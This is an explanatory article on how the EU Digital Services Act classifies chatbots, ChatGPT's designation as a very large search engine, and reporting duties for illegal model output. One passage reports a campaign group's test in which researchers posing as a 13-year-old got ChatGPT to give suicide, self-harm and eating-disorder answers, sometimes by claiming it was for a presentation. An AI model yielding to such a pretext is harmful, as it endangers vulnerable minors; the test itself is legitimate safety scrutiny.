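# The EU Digital Services Act and liability for illegal content produced by language models

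## What the Digital Services Act regulates and what counts as illegal content

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's main law on how online services must deal with illegal content. It is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to turn it into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in December 2020. It entered into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It also covers companies with no office in Europe if they have a significant number of users in a member state or aim a service at one.

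The Digital Services Act covers intermediaries, which are businesses that carry information for other people, such as internet providers and social networks. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. When a user types a request (a prompt), it composes a reply (its output) that nobody wrote beforehand. Much of the legal difficulty over chatbots in the EU comes from this mismatch between what they do and what the law covers. In *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, Ershad Tavanadoost (2026) traces the mismatch to around 2000, when EU legislators settled the law's basic categories with companies in mind that transmitted or stored material from third parties.

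### Intermediaries and their duties

The DSA keeps three categories of intermediary service from the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A mere conduit, such as a virtual private network or an internet telephony service, provides access to a network or transmits information supplied by a user. A caching service also transmits users' information but keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, as content delivery networks do. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, as with cloud storage, web hosting or posts on a social network. Each category has a liability exemption, which protects the company from liability for its users' material if certain conditions are met.

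These labels apply to individual services. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, classification depends on what a service technically does and is assessed case by case. If only some of a company's services fall within the DSA's scope, the law applies only to those. For example, an online newspaper is not an intermediary for the articles it publishes under its own editorial responsibility, but it hosts the comments that readers leave underneath.

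Duties build up with the type and size of the service, and each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Service | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary service | Contact points for authorities and users; a legal representative in the EU if the company has no establishment there; terms that explain how it moderates content; a yearly report on moderation | 11–15 |
| Hosting service | A way for anyone to report illegal content, and a decision on each report; reasons for users whose material the company restricts; a report to the authorities on suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 16–18 |
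| Online platform (a hosting service that also spreads users' material to the public) | A complaints system; access to out-of-court dispute settlement; priority for reports from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies with official approval | 19–28 |
| Very large online platform or search engine | Yearly risk assessment; measures to reduce the risks; independent audits; a supervisory fee | 33–43 |

Online marketplaces have further duties concerning their traders. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the yearly report and most of the platform duties, but like every hosting service, they must accept reports of illegal content. The top tier starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and applies only once the Commission has formally designated the service. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports 28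 designated services, including ChatGPT.

Supervision also depends on a service's tier. Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent national authority, and a company answers to the coordinator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. A company with no establishment in the EU answers to the authority of the country where its legal representative is based, and if it has not appointed one, every member state may act. Only the Commission enforces the special duties of the largest services, and it can also take over enforcement of their ordinary duties. A user in Portugal can complain about a company based in Ireland to the Portuguese coordinator, which assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, passes it to the Irish coordinator.

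Article 8 bars authorities from placing intermediaries under a general duty to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still issue orders about specific cases. Companies may also check material voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose the liability exemption merely for doing so diligently and in good faith. The ban is in some tension with the rules for the top tier, where a company must reduce its risks and may need to test and adapt its algorithms to do so. It is also unclear how far the ban protects a chatbot company from a demand to screen its model's replies, because the words "transmit or store" fit a file that a user has uploaded better than a sentence that a model has just composed.

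### Where illegality comes from

Article 3(h) of the DSA defines illegal content as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, breaks EU law or the law of any member state, whatever the subject of that law. The national law must itself comply with EU law. The DSA has no list of forbidden content, and the definition covers breaches of criminal law, copyright, consumer protection law and much else. Examples in recital 12 include images of child sexual abuse, online stalking, counterfeit goods and the illegal sale of live animals.

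In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen (2026) told the European Parliament that national law determines what content is illegal and that other EU laws do so only "exceptionally". The European Commission's *Digital Services Act questions and answers* lists terrorist content, child sexual abuse material and illegal hate speech as categories defined at EU level.

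The same sentence can be a crime in one member state and lawful in another. The European Commission advises that, as a general rule, a company should remove such content only in the territory where it is illegal. A social network can do this by hiding a post from users in one country. A chatbot has no post to hide, so the company behind it would have to make the model answer differently depending on the user's country.

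Sometimes illegality depends on what someone does with the information. Under Recital 12, an eyewitness video of a possible crime is not illegal content merely because it shows an illegal act, provided that recording or publishing it is lawful. The same distinction matters for a model's output, because many offences require publication and a chat usually has only one reader.

### Five sample answers

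Suppose a chatbot produces a false accusation against a named person, a denial of the Holocaust, a sexualised image of a real person, wrong information about voting, and bad medical advice.

The false accusation is the clearest example of illegal content. All member states protect reputation in some form, and a fabricated claim that a named surgeon lost her licence for fraud would ordinarily break the law in each of them once it reached a third person. The kind of law differs between states. Germany treats defamation as both a crime and a civil wrong, whereas Ireland abolished its crime of libel in the Defamation Act 2009 and now deals with defamation through civil claims.

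A sexualised image of a real person, made without consent, belongs in the same group, but the legal boundaries are less clear. EU law has treated sexually explicit images of children as child sexual abuse material since 2011, including realistic images that are not photographs. For adults, a 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make sexually explicit fakes and then publish them without consent, where serious harm is likely. Member states have until June 2027 to put this into national law. A fake image of someone in a bikini may not be explicit enough for the new offence, in which case its legality depends on national rules about privacy and the use of a person's likeness.

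Holocaust denial is illegal under very different conditions across EU member states. A 2008 EU decision on racism obliges them to criminalise denial under certain conditions but left them considerable discretion. *Criminalizing Holocaust Denial in the EU* (Rhein-Fischer, Mensing and colleagues, 2025) compares the law in all 27 states as of March 2025. Austria punishes public denial alone with six months to five years in prison, or one to ten years when the statement appears in a medium that makes it accessible to many people. Slovenia also punishes denial whether or not it is likely to stir up hatred. In Spain, prosecutors must show that the denial promotes or encourages a climate of violence, hostility, hatred or discrimination. This condition grew out of a 2007 ruling in which the Constitutional Court struck down punishment for denial alone. Sweden had no specific offence until 2024. Denmark,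 Estonia, Finland and Ireland had only their general laws against hate crime.

Publishing a sentence that denies the Holocaust, without any call to hatred, is a serious offence in Austria but probably not an offence in Denmark. However, the Austrian and Spanish provisions both require the denial to be made "publicly". A chatbot's reply to one user in a private chat may not meet that requirement, but this changes if the user posts the reply or the chatbot itself replies in a public thread.

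Wrong voting information is usually harmful but lawful. If a chatbot says polling stations close at nine when they close at eight, some people may lose their vote, but no general EU rule forbids giving wrong information about an election. National law can punish deliberate deception. Section 108a of Germany's criminal code, for example, applies to anyone who tricks a voter into not voting. It does not cover honest errors, which most chatbot mistakes seem to be.

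Bad medical advice, such as a mistaken statement about a safe dose, is also not illegal content simply because it is dangerous. It can become illegal through its connection with an activity, for instance when the text advertises an unauthorised medicine.

The DSA partly addresses lawful but harmful output. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess their systemic risks, which are society-wide dangers that arise from how a service works or how people use it. These include negative effects on elections and public health. The duty concerns the service as a whole, and a single wrong answer does not breach it. The maker of a small chatbot that gives out the wrong polling hours has no comparable duty under the DSA, but it can forbid such output in its own terms, as many companies do.

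### Illegal content, breach of duty, liability

The law separates three questions that news reports about chatbots often conflate: whether the content is illegal, whether the company broke a duty under the DSA, and whether the company is liable to a victim or a prosecutor. The surgeon's case shows why the answers can differ.

Whether the accusation is illegal depends on the defamation law of the country concerned, not on the DSA, and a court decides any dispute.

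Whether the company broke a DSA duty depends on its own conduct. If its service counts as a hosting service for the material in question, it must handle reports of illegal content diligently. It breaches that duty if the surgeon reports the accusation and it never looks at her report, even if the accusation later turns out to be true. If it promptly examines the report and removes the text, it has probably complied with the DSA, even though the content was illegal. A company can also breach the DSA when no illegal content is involved, for example if it runs a designated search engine and skips the yearly risk assessment. Regulators can fine companies for breaches, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

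Other EU laws and, above all, national law determine whether a company is liable to the surgeon, or criminally liable. According to recital 17, the DSA's liability rules establish only when an intermediary cannot be held liable for users' illegal content, never when it can. The duties in the table above are independent of liability, according to recital 41, so each needs its own assessment. A company can therefore comply with every DSA duty and still lose a defamation case if the exemption does not cover the words in question. However, under Article 54, users may seek compensation for losses they suffer because a company broke its DSA duties.

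### The parts of a language-model product

What people call "the chatbot" is several pieces of software working together, and the legal position can differ from piece to piece.

- The model itself generates the output. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical values that training has fixed, and nobody can look up a stored sentence in it and delete it the way one deletes a post.
- System instructions are text that the company places ahead of each conversation, normally out of the user's sight, to set the tone and rule out certain subjects.
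- Filters are separate programs that check prompts or outputs and block some of them.
- The interface is the website or app. It often stores past conversations and may let users publish them through a link.
- A search tool, where there is one, fetches web pages and feeds their text to the model, which then works it into the answer.

The model developer trains and supplies the model, and the operator offers a finished product to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank that rents a developer's model for its customer-service page is only an operator. The bank can usually rewrite the system instructions, tighten the filters or switch off the search tool, but it cannot retrain the model. The difference in control matters when an authority wants something stopped, because recital 27 advises that orders should as a general rule go to the provider with the technical and operational ability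 to act against the specific item.

The origin of an illegal sentence also matters. The model may have generated the false claim about the surgeon as a plausible continuation of the prompt, without drawing on any source. It may also have paraphrased a defamatory web page that the search tool fetched, or rewritten an accusation that the user typed and asked it to improve. The three look the same on the screen. Legislators wrote the intermediary rules for information that comes from users, as the typed accusation does. When the model generates the claim itself, no user or website has supplied it. Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service".

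## Which legal category a chatbot falls into

The Commission describes ChatGPT as "hybrid", but the DSA has no hybrid category. A company has duties under the law only if its service meets one of the definitions in Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions* reproduces word for word. Article 2(2) excludes any service that is not an intermediary, even if it reaches its users through one, as almost any website does.

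Two of the three basic categories, mere conduits and caching services, are easy to rule out because they handle transmission, whereas a chatbot composes something new and returns it to the person who asked. The remaining candidates are hosting services, online platforms and search engines.

### Hosting

The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", meaning a user. Suppose someone types an accusation against a surgeon, asks a chatbot to make it more persuasive, and leaves the conversation in the chat history. The operator then stores both the original accusation and the chatbot's version, but only the original clearly came from the user.

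It is doubtful whether a chatbot stores typed text "at the request of" the user, as the definition of hosting requires, since few people open a chatbot to store anything. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that using the service implies the request, because people reopen and continue old conversations, and a chatbot cannot hold a coherent conversation without keeping what the user said earlier. They also point to recital 14, under which information counts as disseminated to the public only at the user's "direct request". The definition of hosting does not include the word "direct", so an indirect request may be enough.

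This reading is reasonable, but it fits some chats better than others. A user who uploads a file for repeated use has plainly asked for storage, while a user who picks ChatGPT's temporary chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days, has if anything asked for the conversation not to be stored.

A chatbot's reply is harder to classify as hosted content. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that users request a model's text but can hardly be said to provide it. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, they relied on *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose its status as a host by giving up its neutrality, for instance by promoting its users' offers. Writing the text involves a company more than promoting someone else's does. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for outputs and base their own argument on prompts and the instructions that users write for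 custom bots.

Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, raised the opposite possibility in a post for the London School of Economics shortly before the DSA applied in full. They suggested that, on a wide reading, the user "provides" the output because the user's query prompted it. That stretches the word a long way, since a person who asks a librarian a question has not provided the answer. The reading is more plausible when a model only translates the user's text or corrects its spelling. The DSA has no test for how much a model must contribute before the user stops being the source of the output.

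An operator therefore probably hosts its users' prompts and files, and probably does not host most of what its model writes.

### Online platform

An online platform differs from other hosting services because it disseminates information to the public. Article 3(k) defines this as making information available, at the request of the user who provided it, to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Under the recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, users in general must be able to reach the information easily without further action by the person who supplied it, whether or not anyone actually looks. A group counts as public only if it admits everyone automatically, without a person deciding whom to admit. Email and private messaging fall outside the definition.

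An ordinary chat does not meet this test because only one person reads it. Repeating the same falsehood to a thousand people in separate chats would not meet it either, because none of them asked the operator to publish anything.

Features built around the chat can qualify as online platforms. ChatGPT lets paying users create custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with added instructions and files, and list them in a searchable directory open to any registered user. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that these public bots qualify. However, Article 3(i) makes an exception for dissemination that is only a minor feature of another service. The exception applies if the feature cannot, for objective and technical reasons, be used without the main service and the company did not integrate it to get around the law. A custom GPT cannot run without ChatGPT. Whether the directory is "minor" depends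 largely on how many people use it, and Lorente and Gardhouse found no public figures for the EU.

Shared conversations come closer to dissemination to the public. Anyone with the link to a shared ChatGPT conversation can open it without anyone's approval. Lorente and Gardhouse still think this falls short, because ChatGPT has no feed or directory where strangers could find the conversation. They think Meta's chatbot, which has shown users' conversations publicly, arguably meets the definition.

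### Search engine

Article 3(j) covers an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". A chatbot meets the last requirement most easily, because a paragraph of prose is a format. Beatriz Botero Arcila made this argument about language models in 2023, and it has since won wide support.

The words "in principle" allow for gaps in coverage. ChatGPT's search function relies on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, and website owners can opt out. Google's coverage is also incomplete; Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. But a bot that searches only one company's help pages, or a database of court rulings, does not come close to covering "all websites".

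The EU's AI Act of 2024 supports treating a chatbot that searches the web as a search engine. Under its recital 119, the DSA's categories should be interpreted in a "technology-neutral" way. The recital gives the example of an online chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output from the combination. ChatGPT with web search comes close to this description. But a recital can only guide interpretation, and this one applies "to the extent that" the chatbot performs such searches.

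Even Google does not clearly meet the requirement that a search engine be an "intermediary service". Article 3(g) lists only conduits, caching and hosting as intermediary services. During the negotiations the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability exemption for caching, but the final law contains no such provision. Recital 28 mentions search engines among the services that can benefit from an exemption, to the extent that they qualify as one of the three types.

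Lorente and Gardhouse class search engines as hosting services because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results, and because several provisions of the DSA treat them alongside online platforms, which are hosting services by definition. Botero Arcila had earlier written that search engines "don't fit squarely" into any category, but she also thought hosting was the most likely one. The weakness of this classification is that it relies on the stored query, while the illegal material is usually in the results, which the person searching did not provide. The classification matters in practice because only hosting services must accept reports of illegal content under Article 16.

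#### When the model does not search

A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training is a much weaker candidate, but Lorente and Gardhouse would still include it. Training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters, and they cite work by Hernandez and colleagues (2024) showing that, for many factual relations, a simple linear transformation of the model's internal representations approximates looking up the answer. Users ask both kinds of system open questions and get answers, so Lorente and Gardhouse consider it too formalistic to exclude a model merely because it consults no websites.

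Article 3(j), however, requires searches of websites. A model working from its parameters visits none and generally cannot trace its answer to a particular page, as Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge. Their functional test would also seem to cover a digital encyclopedia, which answers questions on almost any subject without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine's view that models with fixed datasets arguably fall outside the definition is more convincing.

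### The designation of ChatGPT

The 45 million threshold applies to a "very large online search engine" (VLOSE) as well as a platform. OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search function every six months. Search Engine Land reported that this figure rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million for the six months to the end of September. According to Euronews (2025), this number covered the search capability "and not ChatGPT use as a whole".

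The Commission then took most of a year to decide. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the matter in late April 2026, by which time the number of users had reached about 159 million. The number of users was plainly not the obstacle. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) described the difficulty as deciding whether search was a distinct service or part of the chatbot as a whole.

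On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT's latest user figure at the time was 159.1 million, for the six months to March. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

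OpenAI must comply with the stricter duties within four months of notification, "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and submitting to independent audits. Press reports disagree about the deadline. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) also gave OpenAI four months, but "until the end of November", only three months after the announcement.

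#### What the decision covers

The European Commission's public reasoning for designating ChatGPT consists of two sentences in a press release. The Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. The designation names ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's user figures are for "ChatGPT search". The Commission did not address conversations in which the model does not search in the release.

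Within days, a narrow reading of the decision emerged that would leave most of ChatGPT's conversations outside the DSA. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) relayed this reading from Politico. Under it, a request for the names of candidates in a local election would be covered, but a discussion about whom to vote for might not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that risks such as emotional dependency fall outside the law's strongest duties.

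The broader reading, that the DSA applies to all of ChatGPT, starts from the name used in the designation. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, noted that the designation refers "simply" to ChatGPT, and considered it open whether the Commission would apply the DSA to the search features or to the whole service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also found no sign that the decision separates search from ChatGPT's other functions. They considered this consistent with earlier designations, such as that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service.

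Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the Act could also cover the chat function as a related system, even if it is not a search engine. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". The press release gives this reading some support because it mentions the Commission's power to examine the functionalities behind each service and "any related system". On this reading, OpenAI would have to consider the chat function in its risk assessment, but a search engine's other duties would not automatically apply to it.

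This is the most persuasive account of the decision so far, but it is inferred from a press release. The Next Web had not seen the full text when it wrote on 4 September, and experts told Politico that OpenAI's exact duties were hard to know without it. Separating the functions would also be difficult in practice. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, so one answer in a conversation may draw on live websites while the next does not, and the user may not notice.

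The Next Web also argued that the Commission avoided giving OpenAI a liability exemption by choosing the label "search engine" over "platform". This overstates the difference, because under recital 28 search engines can also qualify for the exemption on certain conditions, and neither label determines who is liable for a sentence the model wrote.

### Counting users

Under Article 3(q), an active user of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". Indexing a web page means recording its contents in a structured database so that a search can find it quickly. The definition of a search engine in Article 3(j) does not mention indexing, so a service could in theory be a search engine but have hardly any users who count as active.

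OpenAI counts only people who use its search features. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because search is available to all of them and the model determines when to use it. They say ChatGPT searches for at least 46% of prompts, but they cite a Forbes article about company culture for this figure, so it may be unreliable. They also quote the definition at one point as information "indexed or presented", which would be a looser test than the law's.

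Their own treatment of custom GPTs counts against the wide approach. They exclude users who merely could open a custom bot, because recital 77 counts only people who actually engage with the specific service. The same recital covers search engines, and someone who uses ChatGPT only to write birthday poems has access to search but has not engaged with it.

The dispute does not affect ChatGPT, because even the narrow count is far above the 45 million threshold, but it could determine whether a smaller competitor exceeds it. A chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 30 million see an answer based on a web search, would be under the threshold by OpenAI's method and over it by Lorente and Gardhouse's. The narrow method also gives an operator some influence over its own count, because the operator can adjust how often the model searches the web.

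ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the top tier, according to Pinsent Masons. Other providers have disclosed less. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, states that its EU users were "well below" 45 million in the six months to 31 October 2025, but gives no number and does not name the category it thinks applies. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion monthly users worldwide, but a worldwide total does not show whether a service meets the EU threshold. SiliconANGLE (2026) also noted that Google has not explained how it defines a monthly user. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, advised companies with retrieval features and many European users to treat designation as a question of "when", not "if". This advice is sound for assistants that search the open web, but less so for those that do not.

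### Can a generator be an intermediary at all?

Some scholars doubt that chatbots fit the existing categories. Joan Barata of Católica University in Porto told Jahangir that ChatGPT does not seem to belong to any of the three basic ones. He also thought that calling it a search engine would strain the term, because only some of its features are search in the strict sense. He would distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers. Bassini objects on grounds of neutrality. An intermediary has no editorial responsibility for what it carries, and a search engine points to material other people produced, whereas a chatbot appears to produce most of its material itself.

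If this is right, the consequence is severe. Under Article 2(2) a pure generator would have no DSA duties, however many people used it.

The objection is strong for a standalone model but weaker for a product with several functions. Recital 18 refers to information that comes from "the provider of the intermediary service itself", so the legislators expected that an intermediary might also supply its own material. Because the DSA applies service by service, a chatbot that searches the web can be an intermediary for its search function without being one for everything it writes. Much then depends on whether a summary of ten web pages is still a search result, and Barata and the Commission evidently disagree about that.

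In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi defended designation by looking at what the service does for its users. They noted that the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider" when it fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, and they proposed the same for "search engine". The precedent is limited, because deciding which company provides a service is different from deciding what kind of service it is. They also treated the damage that chatbots may do to news publishers as evidence for their interpretation, but designation depends on the type of service and its number of users. The risks become relevant after designation, when the company has to assess them.

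In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Bassini and Andrea Palumbo accept that the DSA fits generative AI poorly, but they propose applying it anyway or creating a special regime modelled on it. They call this a stick-and-carrot approach because it combines duties, such as risk assessment and cooperation with trusted flaggers, with a milder liability regime for illegal output. They point out that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to the model, while some dangers arise in the finished product. For example, a chatbot that encourages self-harm may need warnings in its interface as well as a safer model.

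Their proposal has practical advantages, especially for small companies, which would gain the liability exemption without the duties of the top tier. But it is mainly an argument about what the law should be. If a court found that a generator fell outside Article 3, it could not treat the generator as covered just because the result would be useful.

No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI as of February 2026, according to Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have challenged their designations before the EU courts, and a similar challenge by a chatbot company would put the question to judges.

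### Six deployments

The same model can fall into different categories depending on the product that uses it. The table gives the most likely category for six common arrangements, with as much certainty as the law and the Commission's practice allow.

| Deployment | Likeliest result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Search engine when it searches; hosting service for stored prompts and files | High for search, moderate for hosting |
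| Chatbot without web search | Hosting service for stored prompts and files; its replies fall outside | Moderate |
| Bot inside a social network | Covered through the platform when it replies in public; mostly outside the platform rules in private messages | High in public, moderate in private |
| AI summaries in a search engine | Part of the search engine, or a system related to it | High |
| User-made bots and shared chats | Hosting; a public directory of bots is probably an online platform, an unlisted link probably not | High for hosting, moderate for the rest |
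| Retailer's support bot | Outside the DSA | High |

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the best-known example of a bot inside a social network. X, then called Twitter, was on the Commission's first list of very large platforms, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different had it been part of a social network, "as Grok is". The Commission can thus deal with such a bot through the platform's duties without classifying it separately. Bassini and Palumbo see a gap here, since the Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok as a system in its own right.

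The bot's individual posts are harder to classify than the platform. Under Article 3(k), dissemination must happen at the request of the user "who provided the information". A person who tags the bot in a public thread has asked for a public reply but has not written it. This difficulty does not arise if an outside company runs the bot through an ordinary account. The company is a user of the social network, because the definition of a user includes businesses, and the network hosts its posts as it does any other user's.

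The DSA's platform duties mostly do not apply to private messaging, which falls outside the definition of a platform because it is "interpersonal communication". Vermeulen and Lemoine discussed My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat users could reach only through its messaging service, and concluded that these duties would not cover it directly. They conceded that a conversation with a machine is hardly "interpersonal", but doubted that adding a bot changes the nature of the messaging service.

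Google Search and Bing were the first two designated search engines, and they are still search engines when they show an AI-generated summary above the links. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that Bing Chat, as Microsoft's chatbot was then called, could be either an integral part of Bing, subject to all of the search engine's duties, or a "related system", subject to the duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission told Jahangir in 2025 that a language model could be within the DSA's scope if a company integrated it into a designated service. That is consistent with either view, so the remaining uncertainty is how many duties apply.

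**User-made bots and shared chats.** The person who builds a custom bot writes its instructions, uploads its files and expects the operator to store them, so this is close to ordinary hosting. If the instructions contain illegal material, such as a text denying the Holocaust in a country that bans it, the operator is in much the same position as a web host. The bot's replies are again hard to classify, because neither the builder nor the person chatting wrote them. Sharing a conversation may change the answer. A user who reads a reply and then chooses to publish it is more plausibly its provider than one who only received it, although the DSA does not address the point.

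A shop that sells its own shoes and uses a chatbot to answer questions about sizes and returns is not carrying information between other people. This remains true if the shop rents the model and runs it on someone else's cloud, because under Article 2(2) it does not matter whether a service is delivered through an intermediary. There is a small doubt if customers upload photographs of damaged goods, since storing them looks like hosting on a literal reading. Even then, the hosting category would cover only the photographs and not the chatbot's advice.

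If the retailer also runs a marketplace for other traders, that part of its business is an online platform. Its support bot can then serve as the contact point that the DSA requires for users. Under recital 43, the company should make clear that users are talking to a chatbot and let them choose a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI chat window as ChatGPT's contact point for EU users and also lists a telephone number.

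## What a service must do when an illegal answer is reported

Suppose a patient shows the surgeon a chatbot's false claim that she lost her licence for fraud, and the surgeon wants the company to make sure nobody else reads it. Articles 9 to 22 of the DSA contain the ordinary duties that apply to such a complaint.

### Duties of every intermediary

Every intermediary must have a contact point for authorities (Article 11) and another for users (Article 12). OpenAI directs authorities to an online portal, Kodex, and asks them to write in English. The contact point for users might not help the surgeon, because Article 12 covers only people who use the service. Under Article 13, authorities can hold a non-EU company's legal representative liable if the company breaks the DSA.

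Under Article 14, a company's terms must explain how it restricts "information provided by the recipients of the service", including any use of automated decisions and human review. The company must apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. Article 14 clearly covers a ban on certain prompts or uploads. It less clearly requires a company to disclose an instruction that stops its model from discussing named people, since that restricts what the model writes rather than what users provide.

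The terms mostly protect the company. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the November 2025 consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. None of the six promised accurate output, and the terms made users responsible for what the model produced. Such a clause may matter between the company and the patient, but the surgeon never agreed to it.

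She could also ask a court or other authority to order the company to act. The power to issue such orders comes from national law or other EU laws. Articles 9 and 10 only set minimum conditions for an order and require the company to report without undue delay whether and when it complied. An order against illegal content must explain why the content is illegal and enable the company to find it, for instance through an exact web address. It must not cover more territory than necessary. An Article 10 order requests information about a specific user, which could help if someone had typed the accusation into the chatbot, but not if the model had invented it.

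OpenAI received no orders of either kind between February 2024 and the end of 2025, according to its first transparency report and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. However, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for non-content user data and 146 for content in the first half of 2026. These figures are not limited to the EU.

### Notice and action

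Article 16 is the most useful provision for the surgeon, but it binds only hosting services. They must let anyone report specific items of illegal content electronically, so she does not need an account. Her notice should contain:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal;
- its exact electronic location and, where necessary, other information that helps to identify it;
- her name and email address, which the company may not require in reports of child sexual abuse offences;
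- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The company must confirm receipt of the report, decide on it in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the person who made it the outcome and how she can challenge it. The company does not have to agree with her. But if she attaches an extract from the medical register, the falsehood may be obvious without detailed legal analysis, and such a notice can also end the company's liability exemption for the reported answer.

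On its online form, *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for web addresses "where available" and, if possible, the specific law that the content breaks. According to OpenAI's reporting guide, users can also report an answer inside ChatGPT by pressing the thumbs-down button and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". The patient can use this second route, but the surgeon cannot, because the surgeon cannot open the patient's chat. Smaller operators have similar channels. Inflection AI, for example, accepts Article 16 reports about its chatbot Pi through a feedback menu.

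In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that it first checks reported content against its own policies and considers the law only if the content passes and someone has alleged illegality. The surgeon might therefore get the answer removed without the company deciding whether it was defamatory. This is faster than a legal analysis and doesn't weaken her notice, but it leaves little record of how the company interprets national law. The company's published counts of notices are similarly limited because, according to OpenAI, they are based on the category selected by the person reporting, even where reviewers found a different violation or none.

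*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's reporting form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and obtained answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, sometimes by saying it was for a presentation. They reported each of the 20 most harmful answers separately. After two weeks, OpenAI had replied to one report, without saying which.

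If these were valid Article 16 notices, OpenAI failed to confirm receipt and communicate its decisions without undue delay. But the test does not establish a breach, because CCDH selected the answers for being harmful and did not say which laws they broke. It does suggest people who use the form may hear nothing back. Other services have this problem too. KPMG compared the 2024/25 audit reports on the largest services and found that auditors gave negative opinions on the duty to inform people of decisions on their notices in 43% of reports, more than for any other duty.

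### Reasons for users and reports to the police

Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's material because it is illegal or breaks the terms must explain the decision to that user. The explanation must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the available remedies. The duty also applies when the service suspends an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users with reasons, which is weaker than the law's "shall".

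Article 17, like Article 14, concerns information that the user provided. OpenAI must give the patient reasons if it closes his account because of his prompts. It probably does not have to give reasons when a filter replaces the model's reply with a refusal, because he did not provide the blocked text.

Article 18 is broader because it covers "any information", whatever its source, that makes a hosting service suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. When the service becomes aware of such information, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. A chat in which a user plans an attack can therefore trigger the duty even if the model wrote the most alarming passage. The service does not have to search for such chats. If it cannot tell which member state is concerned, it must inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the police in the country where it is established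 or has its legal representative.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. These are not Article 18 notifications, because the centre is not an authority of a member state. The total also does not show how often OpenAI contacted European police directly.

### Extra remedies on online platforms

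If the accusation appeared in a public post or in the public description of a custom bot, the service would probably count as an online platform. The surgeon would then have several further remedies if the company rejected her notice.

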